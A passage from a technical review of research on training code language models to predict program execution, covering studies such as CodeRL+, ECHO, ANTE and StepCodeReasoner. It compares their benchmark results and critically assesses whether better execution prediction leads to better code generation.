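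Output prediction also improved very little in these mixed runs, from 36.4% to 38.8% with changed-values traces. A model trained only on this kind of trace had reached 79.7% when it wrote out each step before answering. The low scores suggest that the models in the mixed runs answered directly. If so, the result fits the addition experiment of Nye and colleagues, where practice at writing steps helped a model little when it had to answer without them.

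Training on one direction of prediction also slightly hurt the other. Training on output prediction lowered input prediction from 42.9% to 41.1%, and training on input prediction lowered output prediction from 36.4% to 34.8%. The 8B models in *CWM*, by contrast, improved at both. A 10% share of output-only examples cut the MBPP score from 52.2% to 23.8%, although the model still solved 65.2% of problems when given ten attempts. It could probably still program, but may have learned to answer in the wrong form.

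Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do Code Semantics Help?*, compared more models and formats and reached a clearly negative conclusion. They fine-tuned three models in two stages. In the first stage, the models learned to repair buggy functions, either with traces or, in the matched control, without them. The traces came in five forms: NExT's comments, CodeExecutor's separate list, a changes-only version of that list, and two versions of SemCoder's narration. In the second stage, all the models trained on the same data for other tasks. The table shows the narrated version that did best overall and three versions without traces.

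| Model | First-stage data | Repair | MBPP | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench, easy | CRUXEval output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Untuned model | 17.7 | 71.9 | 41.5 | 40.8 | 40.4 |
| | None, second stage only | 25.4 | 72.9 | 43.7 | 12.6 | 55.4 |
| | Repair, no traces | 39.2 | 75.9 | 45.4 | 35.7 | 56.6 |
| | Repair, narrated traces | 40.5 | 76.4 | 45.7 | 29.0 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Untuned model | 20.1 | 58.6 | 31.4 | 27.3 | 36.2 |
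| | None, second stage only | 24.9 | 73.7 | 44.1 | 18.1 | 55.9 |
| | Repair, no traces | 29.1 | 59.1 | 31.6 | 8.4 | 54.0 |
| | Repair, narrated traces | 29.4 | 61.9 | 33.4 | 14.7 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Untuned model | 20.9 | 63.7 | 29.8 | 32.8 | 41.5 |
| | None, second stage only | 19.8 | 61.4 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 55.6 |
| | Repair, no traces | 24.9 | 58.4 | 25.1 | 6.7 | 57.5 |
| | Repair, narrated traces | 26.2 | 62.2 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 56.8 |

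BigCodeBench is a set of 1,140 generation tasks that use common Python libraries.

The paper's main evidence against traces is that a model not trained on them had the best generation score in 7 of 9 cases (three models on three benchmarks). In those seven cases, the untuned model scored best five times and the model that skipped the repair stage twice, while the matched control never did. The results show that fine-tuning often lowered scores, especially on LiveCodeBench, but they are weak evidence about the effect of traces.

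The best trace format beat the matched control in all nine cases. This comparison is biased toward traces because it sets the best of five runs against a single control run. If traces made no difference, at least one of the five would still beat the control 5/6 of the time, and this would happen in all nine cases with a probability of about (5/6)⁹, or 19%.

Across all formats, models trained with traces scored higher than the control in 31 of 45 comparisons, lower in 13 and the same in one. The average difference was -1.5 points for DeepSeek-Coder, +2.0 for Llama and +2.6 for Gemma. Much of these differences comes from LiveCodeBench, where even the Llama and Gemma models that beat the control did far worse than before any fine-tuning. On repair, the paper credits only SemCoder's narration with gains, of at most 1.4 points, although NExT's comments did equally well on Gemma. The results fit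 a small and inconsistent benefit better than no benefit.

Other choices, such as the training method, affected results more than traces did. Wang and colleagues also tried LoRA, which uses less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. LoRA gave better results than full fine-tuning in 11 of 12 cases for Llama and Gemma but usually worse ones for DeepSeek-Coder. The gap between training methods reached 21.6 points.

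The paper is inconsistent about whether the models read the traces or had to predict them. Its formal definition puts the trace in the input, next to the buggy code, with only the corrected code as the target, and the introduction also describes adding traces to the prompt. But the captions of the main results table and the method diagram refer to traces in the model's output. If the traces were in the input, training did not require the models to learn to simulate code, and the study tests whether reading traces during training is useful. If they were in the output, the study tests trace prediction, but only on buggy functions that the model was about to repair.

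In either case, the models didn't get better at prediction. The models trained with traces did better than the control in six of 15 comparisons on CRUXEval output and worse in nine. The second-stage data included reasoning examples from SemCoder's dataset, so the control had probably already been trained to state what code does. Because the study found hardly any improvement in prediction, it is a weak test of whether better prediction leads to better generation.

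### Giving the model a real trace

Ni and colleagues used traces as input in their method, NExT. They gave Google's PaLM 2-L a buggy function with its real trace and asked for an explanation and a fix. They sampled 32 answers to each difficult problem, kept those whose code passed the tests, and fine-tuned the original model on them. They then repeated the process with the improved model, for ten rounds in total. On a repair benchmark made from MBPP, the share of bugs fixed at the first attempt rose from 23.2% to 49.3%.

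The controls suggest that most of the gain did not come from traces:

| PaLM 2-L | Fix rate with traces in the prompt (%) | Fix rate without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.2 | 19.0 |
| Trained with traces | 49.3 | 40.8 |
| Trained without traces | not tested | 44.1 |

Training without traces raised the fix rate by 25.1 points, almost as much as the 26.1 points from training with them. The model mainly benefited from practising on its own successful repairs. Before training, including a real trace in the prompt raised the fix rate by about four points. After training, the full method's fix rate was about five points higher than that of the version without traces.

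The table also shows no sign that training with traces gave the model lasting knowledge about how code runs. When Ni and colleagues removed the traces at test time, the model trained with them fixed fewer bugs than the model trained without them, a deficit of 3.3 points. The unfamiliar prompt could explain part of that deficit.

Traces seemed to help more when the model did not explain its reasoning. On a repair version of HumanEval, a model trained to produce fixes without explanations scored 44.5% with traces and 31.4% without them. With explanations, the scores were 42.5% with traces and 38.1% without. Writing an explanation may lead the model to work out some of the information that a trace would have provided.

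NExT therefore supports giving a model a real trace when it repairs a bug. It doesn't show that a model trained to predict traces will write better functions from a description. When Wang and colleagues later fine-tuned models using the NExT format, DeepSeek-Coder scored 1.6 points below the control on repair, Llama matched it, and Gemma scored 1.3 points above it. They also found that most trace formats brought no reliable benefit when added to prompts at test time.

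### Gains on other tasks

CodeExecutor, a 2023 model by Liu and colleagues, learned to predict execution traces, and the researchers used it to rank programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI code model. Codex wrote 200 answers to each HumanEval problem. CodeExecutor predicted what each answer would return on the examples in the problem description, and the researchers ranked the answers by how close those predictions were to the expected results, then scored the top 50. The paper reports that pass@1 rose from 12.48% to 17.87%. Codex itself had not changed, and running the answers would have given the same information without prediction errors.

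Liu and colleagues similarly improved code search, the task of finding other programs that solve the same problem, by comparing the outputs that CodeExecutor predicted for different programs. This raised the search score of one earlier model from 71.86 to 79.13 and that of another from 23.08 to 55.94. These results show that simulated execution has practical uses, but they don't show whether trace training makes a model better at programming.

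SemCoder addresses the question more directly, because Ding and colleagues trained one model both to write code and to narrate its execution. With 6.7 billion parameters, it performed about as well as GPT-3.5-turbo in code generation and in reasoning about execution. But GPT-3.5-turbo is a different model trained on different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the narrations. Wang and colleagues' experiment is a better test. In it, SemCoder's narration format beat the matched control in 8 of the 9 generation comparisons, the best record of any format. The exception was DeepSeek-Coder on LiveCodeBench, which scored 6.7 points below the control.

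*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) also fine-tunes on narrated traces but follows this with reinforcement learning, so its final results combine the two.

Knowing how code runs should be especially useful for making programs faster, because a slow program often spends most of its time on a few lines and a trace shows which ones. Di Menna, Traini and colleagues (2025) tested this on CodeT5+, an open code model, in *Investigating Execution-Aware Language Models for Code Optimization*. They fine-tuned the model on pairs of slow and fast C++ programs, from a dataset of 77,000, to turn the slow version into the fast one.

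The researchers tried four kinds of runtime information: how often each line ran, which lines ran at all, which branches ran, and the final values of variables. They used each kind in three ways. In the first, the model learned to predict the information from the code and an input before learning to optimize code. The second combined this prediction with training to fill in hidden pieces of code. In the third, the model read the information alongside the slow program. None of the twelve resulting models optimized code better than ordinary CodeT5+, and overall they seemed slightly worse.

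The study tested both predicting and reading runtime information, so its negative result doesn't depend on that choice. But the information was much less detailed than a full trace. A count of 10,000 next to a line shows where the program spends its time, but the model still has to think of a better algorithm. Tracing also failed for more than half of the slow programs, often because they crashed or ran past the 500-second limit. Only 9,145 of the 21,713 distinct training programs produced a usable trace, which left less data for the models that read runtime information. The time limit would also have excluded some of the slowest programs.

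### Why the results differ

The table below shows how many points adding traces changed prediction and generation scores in the four comparisons that measured output prediction.

| Study | Output prediction (CRUXEval) | Writing or repairing code |
|---|---|---|
| *CWM*, 8B | +29.3 | SWE-bench Verified -0.2 |
| Gupta and colleagues, 3B | +2.3 | HumanEval -2.5, MBPP +7.6 |
| Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 8B, 10% changed-values traces | +2.4 | HumanEval +1.8, MBPP +0.8 |
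| Wang and colleagues, narration, average of three models | -0.2 | MBPP +2.4 |

The CWM traces made a big difference to output prediction, while the others made little or none. One likely reason is the amount of data. Wang and colleagues' repair sets with traces had 20 to 33 million tokens each, compared with 7.4 billion in CodeTrace and over 120 million traced functions for CWM.

The format of the traces probably matters too. CWM's traces follow short Python functions line by line to a return value, which is close to the CRUXEval task. Training on CodeTrace's different-looking logs greatly improved the prediction of such logs but barely changed CRUXEval scores. The 8B CWM models may also have been able to write out their steps before answering. The finished 32B model scored only 66.6% on CRUXEval when it had to answer at once, below the 8B model's 73.9%.

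The generation results depend heavily on the control. In Wang and colleagues' data, models trained with traces seem to do worse than an untuned model but slightly better than a matched model trained without traces. The matched control is imperfect, since the repair data without traces had 12.5 million tokens, far fewer than any version with traces. Gupta and colleagues kept the total at 100 billion tokens but removed programs along with their logs.

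The benchmarks add a good deal of noise. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the standard error of a difference between two models scoring near 57% is about 5.5 points, which is larger than every HumanEval change in the table. Reliably detecting a real gain of two or three points would require many more problems or repeated training runs. SWE-bench Verified is larger, but an 8B model that solves fewer than one problem in five may fail mostly because it can't find the right file or use its tools properly. Learning how each line runs wouldn't fix those failures. All these benchmarks also check code against a fixed set of cases, so they can't show whether traces reduce property violations on other inputs.

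The table is missing the most important results, which are function-level generation scores for the models that became much better at output prediction. The models that do have such scores had hardly improved at prediction. Meta could easily fill this gap by running the second and third of its 8B models, which differ only in traces, on LiveCodeBench's generation problems.

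## Reinforcement learning that also rewards prediction

Reinforcement learning is well suited to combining practice at writing code with practice at predicting what code does, because the trainer already runs every program the model writes. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the test result from each run. In *CODERL+*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) turned some of the discarded information into prediction exercises. They tested the same models on prediction and function-level generation, and compared them with models that had only practised writing code.

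### From failed programs to prediction exercises

Their method, CodeRL+, builds on GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. For each problem the model writes a group of programs, in this case eight. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then compares each program with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

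Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight programs fail, they have the same reward, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

CodeRL+ makes use of the failures:

1. The model writes eight programs, and the trainer runs them on the tests.
2. For a program that fails, the trainer records the last value that each variable took during the run.
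3. In a later batch, the model gets the failed program, the input and the names of the variables, and must state those last values.
4. The reward is the share of the values it gets right. GRPO compares eight attempts at the same exercise, just as it compares eight programs.

Suppose the model wrote the buggy `largest`, which failed on `[-5, -2]`. Leaving aside the input list, the true final values are -2 for `x` and 0 for `m`. If the model predicts the values that a correct function would produce, it answers -2 for both, gets one of two right and earns a reward of 0.5. If four of the eight attempts make this mistake and the other four get both values right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25. The advantages are then -1 and +1, so the model can learn from a problem it never solved.

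Failed programs also make good exercises because, on an input that exposes a bug, the model can't guess the answer from the function's name.

Jiang and colleagues ask the model to predict only final values because a full trace grows with every pass through a loop. This keeps the exercises short, but the reward doesn't depend on how a variable reached its final value. Training starts with only coding problems because there are no failed attempts to reuse as prediction exercises yet. These exercises later make up 40% of each batch. The control model trained with the same batch size and number of steps, so the CodeRL+ model had less practice at writing code.

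### Better prediction and slightly better code

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open code model from Alibaba, and 27,000 programming problems. Output prediction here means the code execution part of LiveCodeBench.

| Training | HumanEval | LeetCode | LiveCodeBench, generation | Average of the three | Output prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 88.4 | 50.6 | 34.3 | 57.8 | 60.8 |
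| Ordinary GRPO | 87.2 | 60.0 | 35.4 | 60.9 | 66.0 |
| CodeRL+ | 90.9 | 63.3 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 85.0 |

CodeRL+ beat ordinary GRPO by 19 points on output prediction and by 2.8 points on code generation. The paper's headline gain of 4.6% is the 2.8-point gain expressed in relative terms. On LiveCodeBench generation, the difference was only 1.5 points.

Any one of the generation gains could easily be due to chance. The HumanEval gain is six problems out of 164. The LeetCode scores are consistent with a set of 180 problems, which would make that gain six problems too. The standard errors of these two differences are about 3.4 and 5.1 percentage points, respectively, so neither gain is much larger than its standard error.

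The results from other models and algorithms make chance less likely. PPO and REINFORCE++ are alternatives to GRPO that estimate advantages in other ways.

| Model and algorithm | Generation: untrained | Generation: ordinary RL | Generation: CodeRL+ | Prediction: untrained | Prediction: ordinary RL | Prediction: CodeRL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 57.8 | 60.9 | 63.7 | 60.8 | 66.0 | 85.0 |
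| Qwen 7B, PPO | 57.8 | 54.3 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE++ | 57.8 | 56.2 | 63.3 | 60.8 | 58.7 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 30.9 | 30.9 | 42.1 | 40.7 | 26.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 33.5 | 33.5 | 43.4 | 31.1 | 28.0 | 34.9 |

Each generation score is an average of three benchmarks, so the five rows give 15 comparisons between CodeRL+ and ordinary reinforcement learning. CodeRL+ scored higher in 14 and tied in one. The comparisons aren't independent, since all five rows share training problems and benchmarks and three share a model, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be luck.

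### How much the weak baselines explain

In four of the five rows, ordinary reinforcement learning left the average generation score no higher than before training. That is odd, because practice on 27,000 coding problems ought to make a model better at them. The score fell with PPO and REINFORCE++. Llama lost nine points on HumanEval. Jiang and colleagues describe GRPO as sometimes unstable. They gave every algorithm the same settings as CodeRL+, which is fair in one sense, but settings that suit CodeRL+ may not suit plain PPO.

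The biggest gains are all in these four rows. Where ordinary reinforcement learning worked, CodeRL+ added 2.8 points, which is probably the best estimate of what the exercises add when training is already working.

CodeRL+ also beat the untrained models by 3.9 to 11.2 points, so weak baselines don't fully explain its results. But well-tuned ordinary training might have produced much of that improvement too.

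CodeRL+ raised Llama's generation score by 11.2 points but barely changed its output prediction, which went from 40.7% to 40.9%, so better output prediction does not explain the improvement in code. The prediction exercises may have helped by keeping the training stable. Llama initially solved only 12.8% of the LeetCode problems, so it must often have written eight failing programs in a row and received no signal from them. Prediction exercises with partial credit would still have given it a signal. They also seem to have protected Llama's output prediction, which fell to 26.9% under ordinary GRPO.

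The 7B Qwen model shows the opposite pattern, with a huge gain in prediction and a small one in generation. The models that gained most in prediction did not gain most in generation, which suggests that better prediction is not the main cause of better code.

### Which parts of the method matter

Jiang and colleagues also ran three ablations, each changing the exercises in one way, and all three did worse than the full method.

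The first variant drew exercises from all the model's programs, including correct ones. The model earned high rewards on these exercises, which suggests that they were too easy to teach it much. The second used exercises prepared from the coding dataset before training, so they no longer followed the model's current mistakes. In the third, the model predicted only the program's output. This lowered scores on all the tasks, which supports the idea that intermediate values provide useful extra feedback.

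The researchers then used probes, which are simple statistical models that estimate a property from a network's internal activations. Their probes were linear regressions that estimated a variable's runtime value from the activations at its name in code the model had written for HumanEval. The estimates were more accurate for CodeRL+ than for the untrained or GRPO-trained model at every layer, especially in the middle of the network.

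The paper concludes that its models take runtime behaviour into account more when they write code. The probe shows only that information about values is easier to read from the CodeRL+ model, as one would expect after thousands of exercises in stating values. It doesn't show that the model uses this information to choose its next line. To test that, researchers would have to alter the activations and see whether the code changes.

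### Training on prediction alone

Jiang and colleagues also tested three earlier methods that train a model only to predict or reason about code. All three start from the same 7B Qwen model.

| Method | How it trains the model | Output prediction | Average generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 60.8 | 57.8 |
| CODEI/O | Fine-tuning on explanations of inputs and outputs from a stronger model | 57.2 | 51.6 |
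| CodeReasoner | Fine-tuning, then GRPO, on input and output prediction | 78.5 | 57.7 |
| CodeBoost | Reinforcement learning on code reasoning tasks | 67.2 | 58.4 |

CodeReasoner is the clearest evidence against transfer from prediction to generation. It raised output prediction by 17.7 points, but generation fell by 0.1. CodeBoost gained 6.4 points on prediction and 0.6 on generation. CODEI/O lost 6.2 points on generation, but it also got worse at this prediction test, so its result is weak evidence about how better prediction affects a model. Its losses look more like the general damage that fine-tuning often caused in the supervised studies.

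CodeReasoner did improve on a related task, LiveCodeBench's test output prediction, which gives the model no code. It scored 65.1%, compared with 48.8% for the untrained model and 53.2% for CodeRL+. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to CodeReasoner's fine-tuning data, which came from stronger models.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepCodeReasoner*, asked whether CodeReasoner's problem was that it rewarded only the final answer. They adapted its training data and trained the same 7B Qwen model, but with rewards for intermediate values. A language model first adds print statements to each program after important assignments, after loops and before the return. It puts none inside loops, to keep the traces short. The buggy `largest` might become:

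```
def largest(nums):
    m = 0
    print(f'm: {m}')
    for x in nums:
        if x > m:
            m = x
    print(f'm: {m}')
    return m
```

The model being trained reasons its way to the first print statement, states what it will print, and continues to the next. Each correct value earns a reward of 1. The advantage at each print statement has two parts. The first is the usual GRPO comparison with the other attempts at the same point. The second is a bonus for correct values, weighted by 0.3, which grows with the share of later values that are also correct:

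bonus = reward × (1 + share of later values correct)

On `[-5, -2]`, both statements print 0. Suppose one attempt predicts 0 and 0, and another predicts 0 and -2. Both are right at the first statement, so comparing them gives 0. The bonus there is 2 for the attempt that also gets the second value right and 1 for the other, so their advantages are 0.6 and 0.3. At the second statement, the comparison gives +1 and -1, and the correct attempt gets another 0.3. The different bonuses at the first statement are a little strange, since both attempts predicted the same correct value there, and they make sense only if the better attempt also had better reasoning.

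The stepwise rewards made the model's simulations more accurate. On CRUXEval, StepCodeReasoner got 80.7% of intermediate values right, compared with 66.3% for a version rewarded only for final answers. Final answers improved less, but the exact gain is unclear. The full method's CRUXEval output score was 91.6%, while the paper's tables list the other version's score as 88.0% in one place and 84.5% in another.

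StepCodeReasoner's code improved only slightly:

| 7B model | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench, generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 88.4 | 83.5 | 18.2 | 63.4 |
| CodeReasoner | 87.6 | 82.4 | 17.8 | 62.6 |
| StepCodeReasoner | 90.1 | 85.0 | 19.4 | 64.8 |

Wang, Li and colleagues call the improvement strong and report it relative to CodeReasoner, which did worse than the untrained model. Compared with the untrained model, the gain is 1.4 points on average and about three problems on HumanEval. The gain is still interesting because this reinforcement learning didn't include writing programs. But they tested the final-answer version only on prediction, so we don't know whether the stepwise rewards caused the gain in generation.

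So little may carry over because the model predicts best when it can write out the steps, which a model normally doesn't do when writing a function from a description. In another of their tests, the model had to answer directly, without working through the print statements, and its average CRUXEval score dropped from 91.1% to 84.8%, slightly below CodeReasoner's 86.0%. The models of Nye and colleagues also predicted best when they could write out the steps.

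### Learning from what the terminal prints

A software agent gets much more runtime information than a model that writes single functions, because it runs commands in a terminal that returns file listings, error messages and test results. Standard GRPO trains the agent only on the tokens it generates. The terminal output serves as context for the next command, but the agent is not trained to predict it.

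ECHO, a method from Microsoft Research, adds this practice. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, combine two training losses:

total loss = GRPO loss on the agent's words + 0.05 × prediction loss on the terminal's replies

The prediction loss is the same as in ordinary pretraining. If the agent runs `largest` on `[-5, -2]` and the terminal prints 0, training raises the probability the model assigns to 0 after that command. This is an extra loss rather than a reward, and the agent never states a prediction. It adds almost no computation because the model already processes the whole transcript to compute the GRPO loss.

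The researchers trained each of three starting models with and without the extra loss. One was a Qwen3-8B already trained on about 15,000 demonstrations by a stronger agent. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench-2.0, a public benchmark of hard terminal work, and on TBLite, a set of 100 easier tasks.

| Starting model | TerminalBench-2.0, GRPO | TerminalBench-2.0, ECHO | TBLite, GRPO | TBLite, ECHO |
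|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7 | 5.2 | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B with demonstrations | 7.6 | 7.9 | 11.6 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.2 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 15.1 |

The paper emphasizes that ECHO roughly doubled two of the TerminalBench scores. With five attempts at each of 89 tasks, the 8B model succeeded 23 times instead of 12, and the 14B model 48 times instead of 23. The model trained on demonstrations succeeded 35 times instead of 34. The demonstrations may already have taught that model much of what ECHO teaches, such as how a terminal responds to common commands.

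ECHO clearly improved the agents' ability to predict the terminal. On transcripts from a stronger agent, it cut the 14B model's prediction loss from 0.24 to 0.07 on tasks like those in training and from 0.30 to 0.23 on TBLite. GRPO alone made the agents more successful at their tasks but barely changed the prediction loss.

Conversely, the researchers tested whether practice at prediction alone can make an agent more successful. They trained their best 8B model for up to 100 more steps, without rewards, only to predict the terminal's output after the model's own commands. Its success rate rose by 10 points, from about 11%, on a set of Python scripting tasks and by 5.2 points on a set of mixed terminal tasks, but fell by 3.9 points on TBLite.

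This is more direct evidence for transfer than the function-level studies provide, because the model received no information about which attempts had succeeded. However, the gains are the highest measured at any point during the extra training, which overstates them, and on the harder tasks they required removing transcripts with malformed commands. The model had also already completed 500 steps of ECHO training, which used rewards as well as the prediction loss. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that the scripting tasks worked well because Python's error messages and printed values show directly what the agent should change, while TBLite tasks depend more on files and settings that the terminal doesn't show.

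When the weight on prediction was 0.1 instead of 0.05, the agents stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, the agents in some runs ended up issuing useless commands whose results were easy to predict.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) lists two similar methods, PaW and DGS-WM, that also train agents to predict real responses during reinforcement learning. Prediction training can also come before reinforcement learning, as it did in CWM. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Ding, 2026) reports that first training a model to predict how environments respond improved its later results on seven agent benchmarks.

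### Forecasting whether the code will pass

The terminal's output is often uninformative. An editing tool gives the same confirmation whether the agent changes the first line of `largest` to `m = nums[0]`, which fixes the bug, or to `m = 1`, which makes it worse. The agent's own tests can also pass when the official ones fail. Yu (2026) therefore argues in *Predict the Product, Not the Observation* that coding agents should predict the state of the software they are building.

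Yu's method, PreVision, inserts forecasts into the agent's reasoning at important decision points during training. The forecasts are about whether the code will pass the official tests or how the running program will behave, and training uses only those that proved correct. Compared with training without forecasts, PreVision raised the success rate on real repository tasks by 10.4 points on one benchmark, SWE-MM, and by 7.7 points on a combination of two others. It also made the forecasts more accurate.

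These gains are large, but a model trained with PreVision also learns to stop and reflect at important moments, so the comparison with ordinary agent training doesn't show how much of the gain comes from reflection and how much from accurate prediction.

ANTE, a method from Amazon's AWS AI Labs and the University of Maryland, comes with a better control for this. Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *ANTE*, have the agent write three things before every action: a one-sentence summary of the situation, a forecast of whether the next check will pass, and a decision to trust the forecast or abstain. Execution then shows whether the forecast was right. A correct trusted forecast earns a reward of α, and a wrong one costs

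γ = α × q / (1 − q)

where q is a target accuracy. If q were 0.8, a wrong forecast would cost four times what a right one earns, so trusting a forecast would pay only when it had more than an 80% chance of being right. Abstaining costs a small fixed amount. The method also uses these rewards to give individual steps credit or blame, while ordinary GRPO spreads the final result over the whole attempt.

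One control agent reasons and acts as usual. Another also pauses, but only to summarize what has happened so far, without making a forecast. All the agents learned from the same example transcripts and then went through reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

| Agent | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.4 | 41.8 | 51.0 |
| With summaries of the past | 25.2 | 43.4 | 52.4 |
| With forecasts, no credit for steps | 25.4 | 43.6 | 54.2 |
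| Full ANTE | 27.2 | 46.2 | 57.2 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the full ANTE method with the 32B model scored 6.2 points higher than the ordinary agent and 4.8 points higher than the agent with summaries. Without credit for individual steps, forecasting scored barely higher than summarizing at 7B and 14B, and 1.8 points higher at 32B. Most of ANTE's advantage over summaries therefore came from using the forecasts to assign credit.

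During training, the 32B model's share of correct forecasts rose from 44% to 69%. Some of that rise may have come from better code rather than better forecasting. If more of the agent's checks passed, a tendency to forecast success would have produced more correct forecasts.

### Training on the wrong answers

An agent trained to predict may improve for reasons unrelated to what it predicts. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested this in text games with agents built on a 7B Qwen model. The agents were trained to predict what a game would display after an action. One version rewarded predictions for being close to the true next message, another rewarded them for being close to a real message from a different moment in the game, and a third set the reward by a coin flip.

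In ALFWorld, a game of household chores, with the permitted actions listed in the prompt, the results were:

| Training | Correct predictions (%) | Successful attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 |
| True messages | 57.0 | 37.3 |
| Mismatched messages | 27.3 | 34.6 |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.8 | 30.4 |

Training on mismatched messages made the agent much worse at prediction but kept almost 90% of the gain in success, and even training with random rewards kept nearly three quarters of it. When the prompt didn't list the permitted actions, the agent trained on true messages did worst of the three. All the trained agents considered more alternatives before acting and got stuck in loops less often, which probably accounts for much of their improvement.

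Che and colleagues tested their agents on household chores, which differ greatly from programming, and compared them with an untrained model. CodeRL+, ECHO and ANTE all beat controls trained with reinforcement learning, which should already provide many of these general benefits. But in four of the five CodeRL+ settings, the control had gained nothing from its training, so general benefits could still explain the difference there. Jiang and colleagues' ablations vary which programs and values the model predicts, but the target values are always correct. Rewarding the model for matching values from a different program would show whether the targets need to be correct.

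### Values, text and verdicts

The methods ask for different kinds of prediction. Suppose an agent has written the buggy `largest` and is about to run it on `[-5, -2]`, in a test that expects -2:

| Method | What the model learns to predict | Correct prediction here |
|---|---|---|
| CodeReasoner | The output, or an input that gives a known output | 0 |
| StepCodeReasoner | Values at print statements, then the output | `m` is 0, `m` is 0, output 0 |
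| CodeRL+ | The last value of each variable | `x` is -2, `m` is 0 |
| ECHO | The terminal's reply, word by word | The test's error message |
| ANTE | The result of the next check | Fail |
| PreVision | The result of the official tests, or the program's visible behaviour | Fail |

CodeReasoner, StepCodeReasoner and CodeRL+ predict only what the code does. Predicting whether a test will fail also depends on what the code was meant to do, so it is much closer to the judgement a programmer needs when deciding whether to keep an edit. ECHO is in between because it predicts terminal output, which includes test results among other things. Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to teach other kinds of judgement, by rewarding models for good specifications or penalizing code that triggers warnings from static analysis, which examines a program without running it.

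Agents trained to forecast test results beat agents trained without forecasts by about 3 to 10 points. These studies and the CodeRL+ experiments used different models and benchmarks, so the gains aren't directly comparable. A model can also forecast test results without simulating the program. For example, it might learn that long edits to unfamiliar files usually break something, and be right most of the time. The ANTE and PreVision results are good evidence that agents benefit from forecasting outcomes, but much weaker evidence that they benefit from learning how each line runs. CodeRL+ tests the benefit of learning execution more directly, and it produced a gain of about three points where the baseline was sound. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* also trains prediction and code writing together, but its model then uses its predictions to check its programs before submitting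 them.

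## Using the model's predicted execution to choose and repair code

A model that can predict what code will do when it runs can check its own drafts, much as a programmer steps through a function by hand. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, by Gallil Maimon and colleagues at Meta, is the fullest test of this idea. The researchers trained models to simulate contest programs, then had them use the simulations to choose among several answers or fix one. They also repeated both procedures with real execution, which shows how much the prediction errors hurt performance.

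### Training the simulator

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on narrated traces. As in *CWM*, Maimon and colleagues recorded runs and had another model narrate them. Their runs came from about 30 million Python functions and 35,000 contest programs. They dropped narrations that ended with the wrong output and mixed the rest with ordinary reasoning examples in maths and coding.

They also trained control models with the same budget but without the narrated traces. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with more tests per problem.

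| Model | Fine-tuning data | CRUXEval output | MBPP | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench, generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Ordinary mix | 37.5 | 52.2 | 54.3 | 19.5 |
| | With narrated traces | 68.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 | 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary mix | 48.5 | 63.4 | 65.2 | 41.4 |
| | With narrated traces | 75.5 | 63.2 | 65.9 | 41.3 |

The earlier supervised studies did not make this comparison. Output prediction scores rose by 30.5 and 27 points, but no generation score changed by more than 0.8 points. On HumanEval+, the changes amount to one more problem solved in one case and one fewer in the other. These are single training runs, but they are strong evidence that learning to predict execution does not by itself make a model write better code.

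The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model gets a program and an input, reasons through the program's execution, and predicts what it will print. The reward is 1 if the prediction is right and -1 if it is wrong. The researchers built 143,000 of these exercises from contest solutions written by language models. This training greatly improved predictions on contest programs, which are harder to follow than CRUXEval's short functions. On programs written for LiveCodeBench problems, a fine-tuned CWM predicted 30.3% of outputs correctly before reinforcement learning and 89.6% after.

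That version of CWM was trained only on prediction. A model that both writes and checks programs has to be trained to write code and predict its output, so the researchers trained versions of CWM and Qwen 7B on both tasks. They tested them on DMC, a set of 282 contest problems, and LCB-IO, a set of 287 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The CWM version trained on both tasks correctly predicted the output of its own programs 80.2% of the time on DMC and 86.5% on LCB-IO.

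### Choosing among candidates

A contest problem usually comes with one to four public tests, which the model can see, and a larger set of hidden tests that decide whether an answer is correct. In the simpler of the two procedures, the model writes *k* programs, simulates each one on the public tests, and submits the program that it expects to pass the most:

chosen program = argmax over *s* in *S* of Σₜ 1[ M(*s*, inₜ) = outₜ ]

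*S* is the set of candidates, M(*s*, inₜ) is the output the model predicts for program *s* on test *t*, and outₜ is the expected output. The bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise. The procedure breaks ties at random.

Suppose the problem is to write `largest`, and the public tests expect 4 for `[3, 1, 4]` and -2 for `[-5, -2]`. The model has written three candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted output, `[3, 1, 4]` | Predicted output, `[-5, -2]` | Matches |
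|---|---|---|---|
| Starts `m` at 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Starts `m` at the first element | 4 | -2 | 2 |
| Returns the last element | 4 | -2 | 2 |

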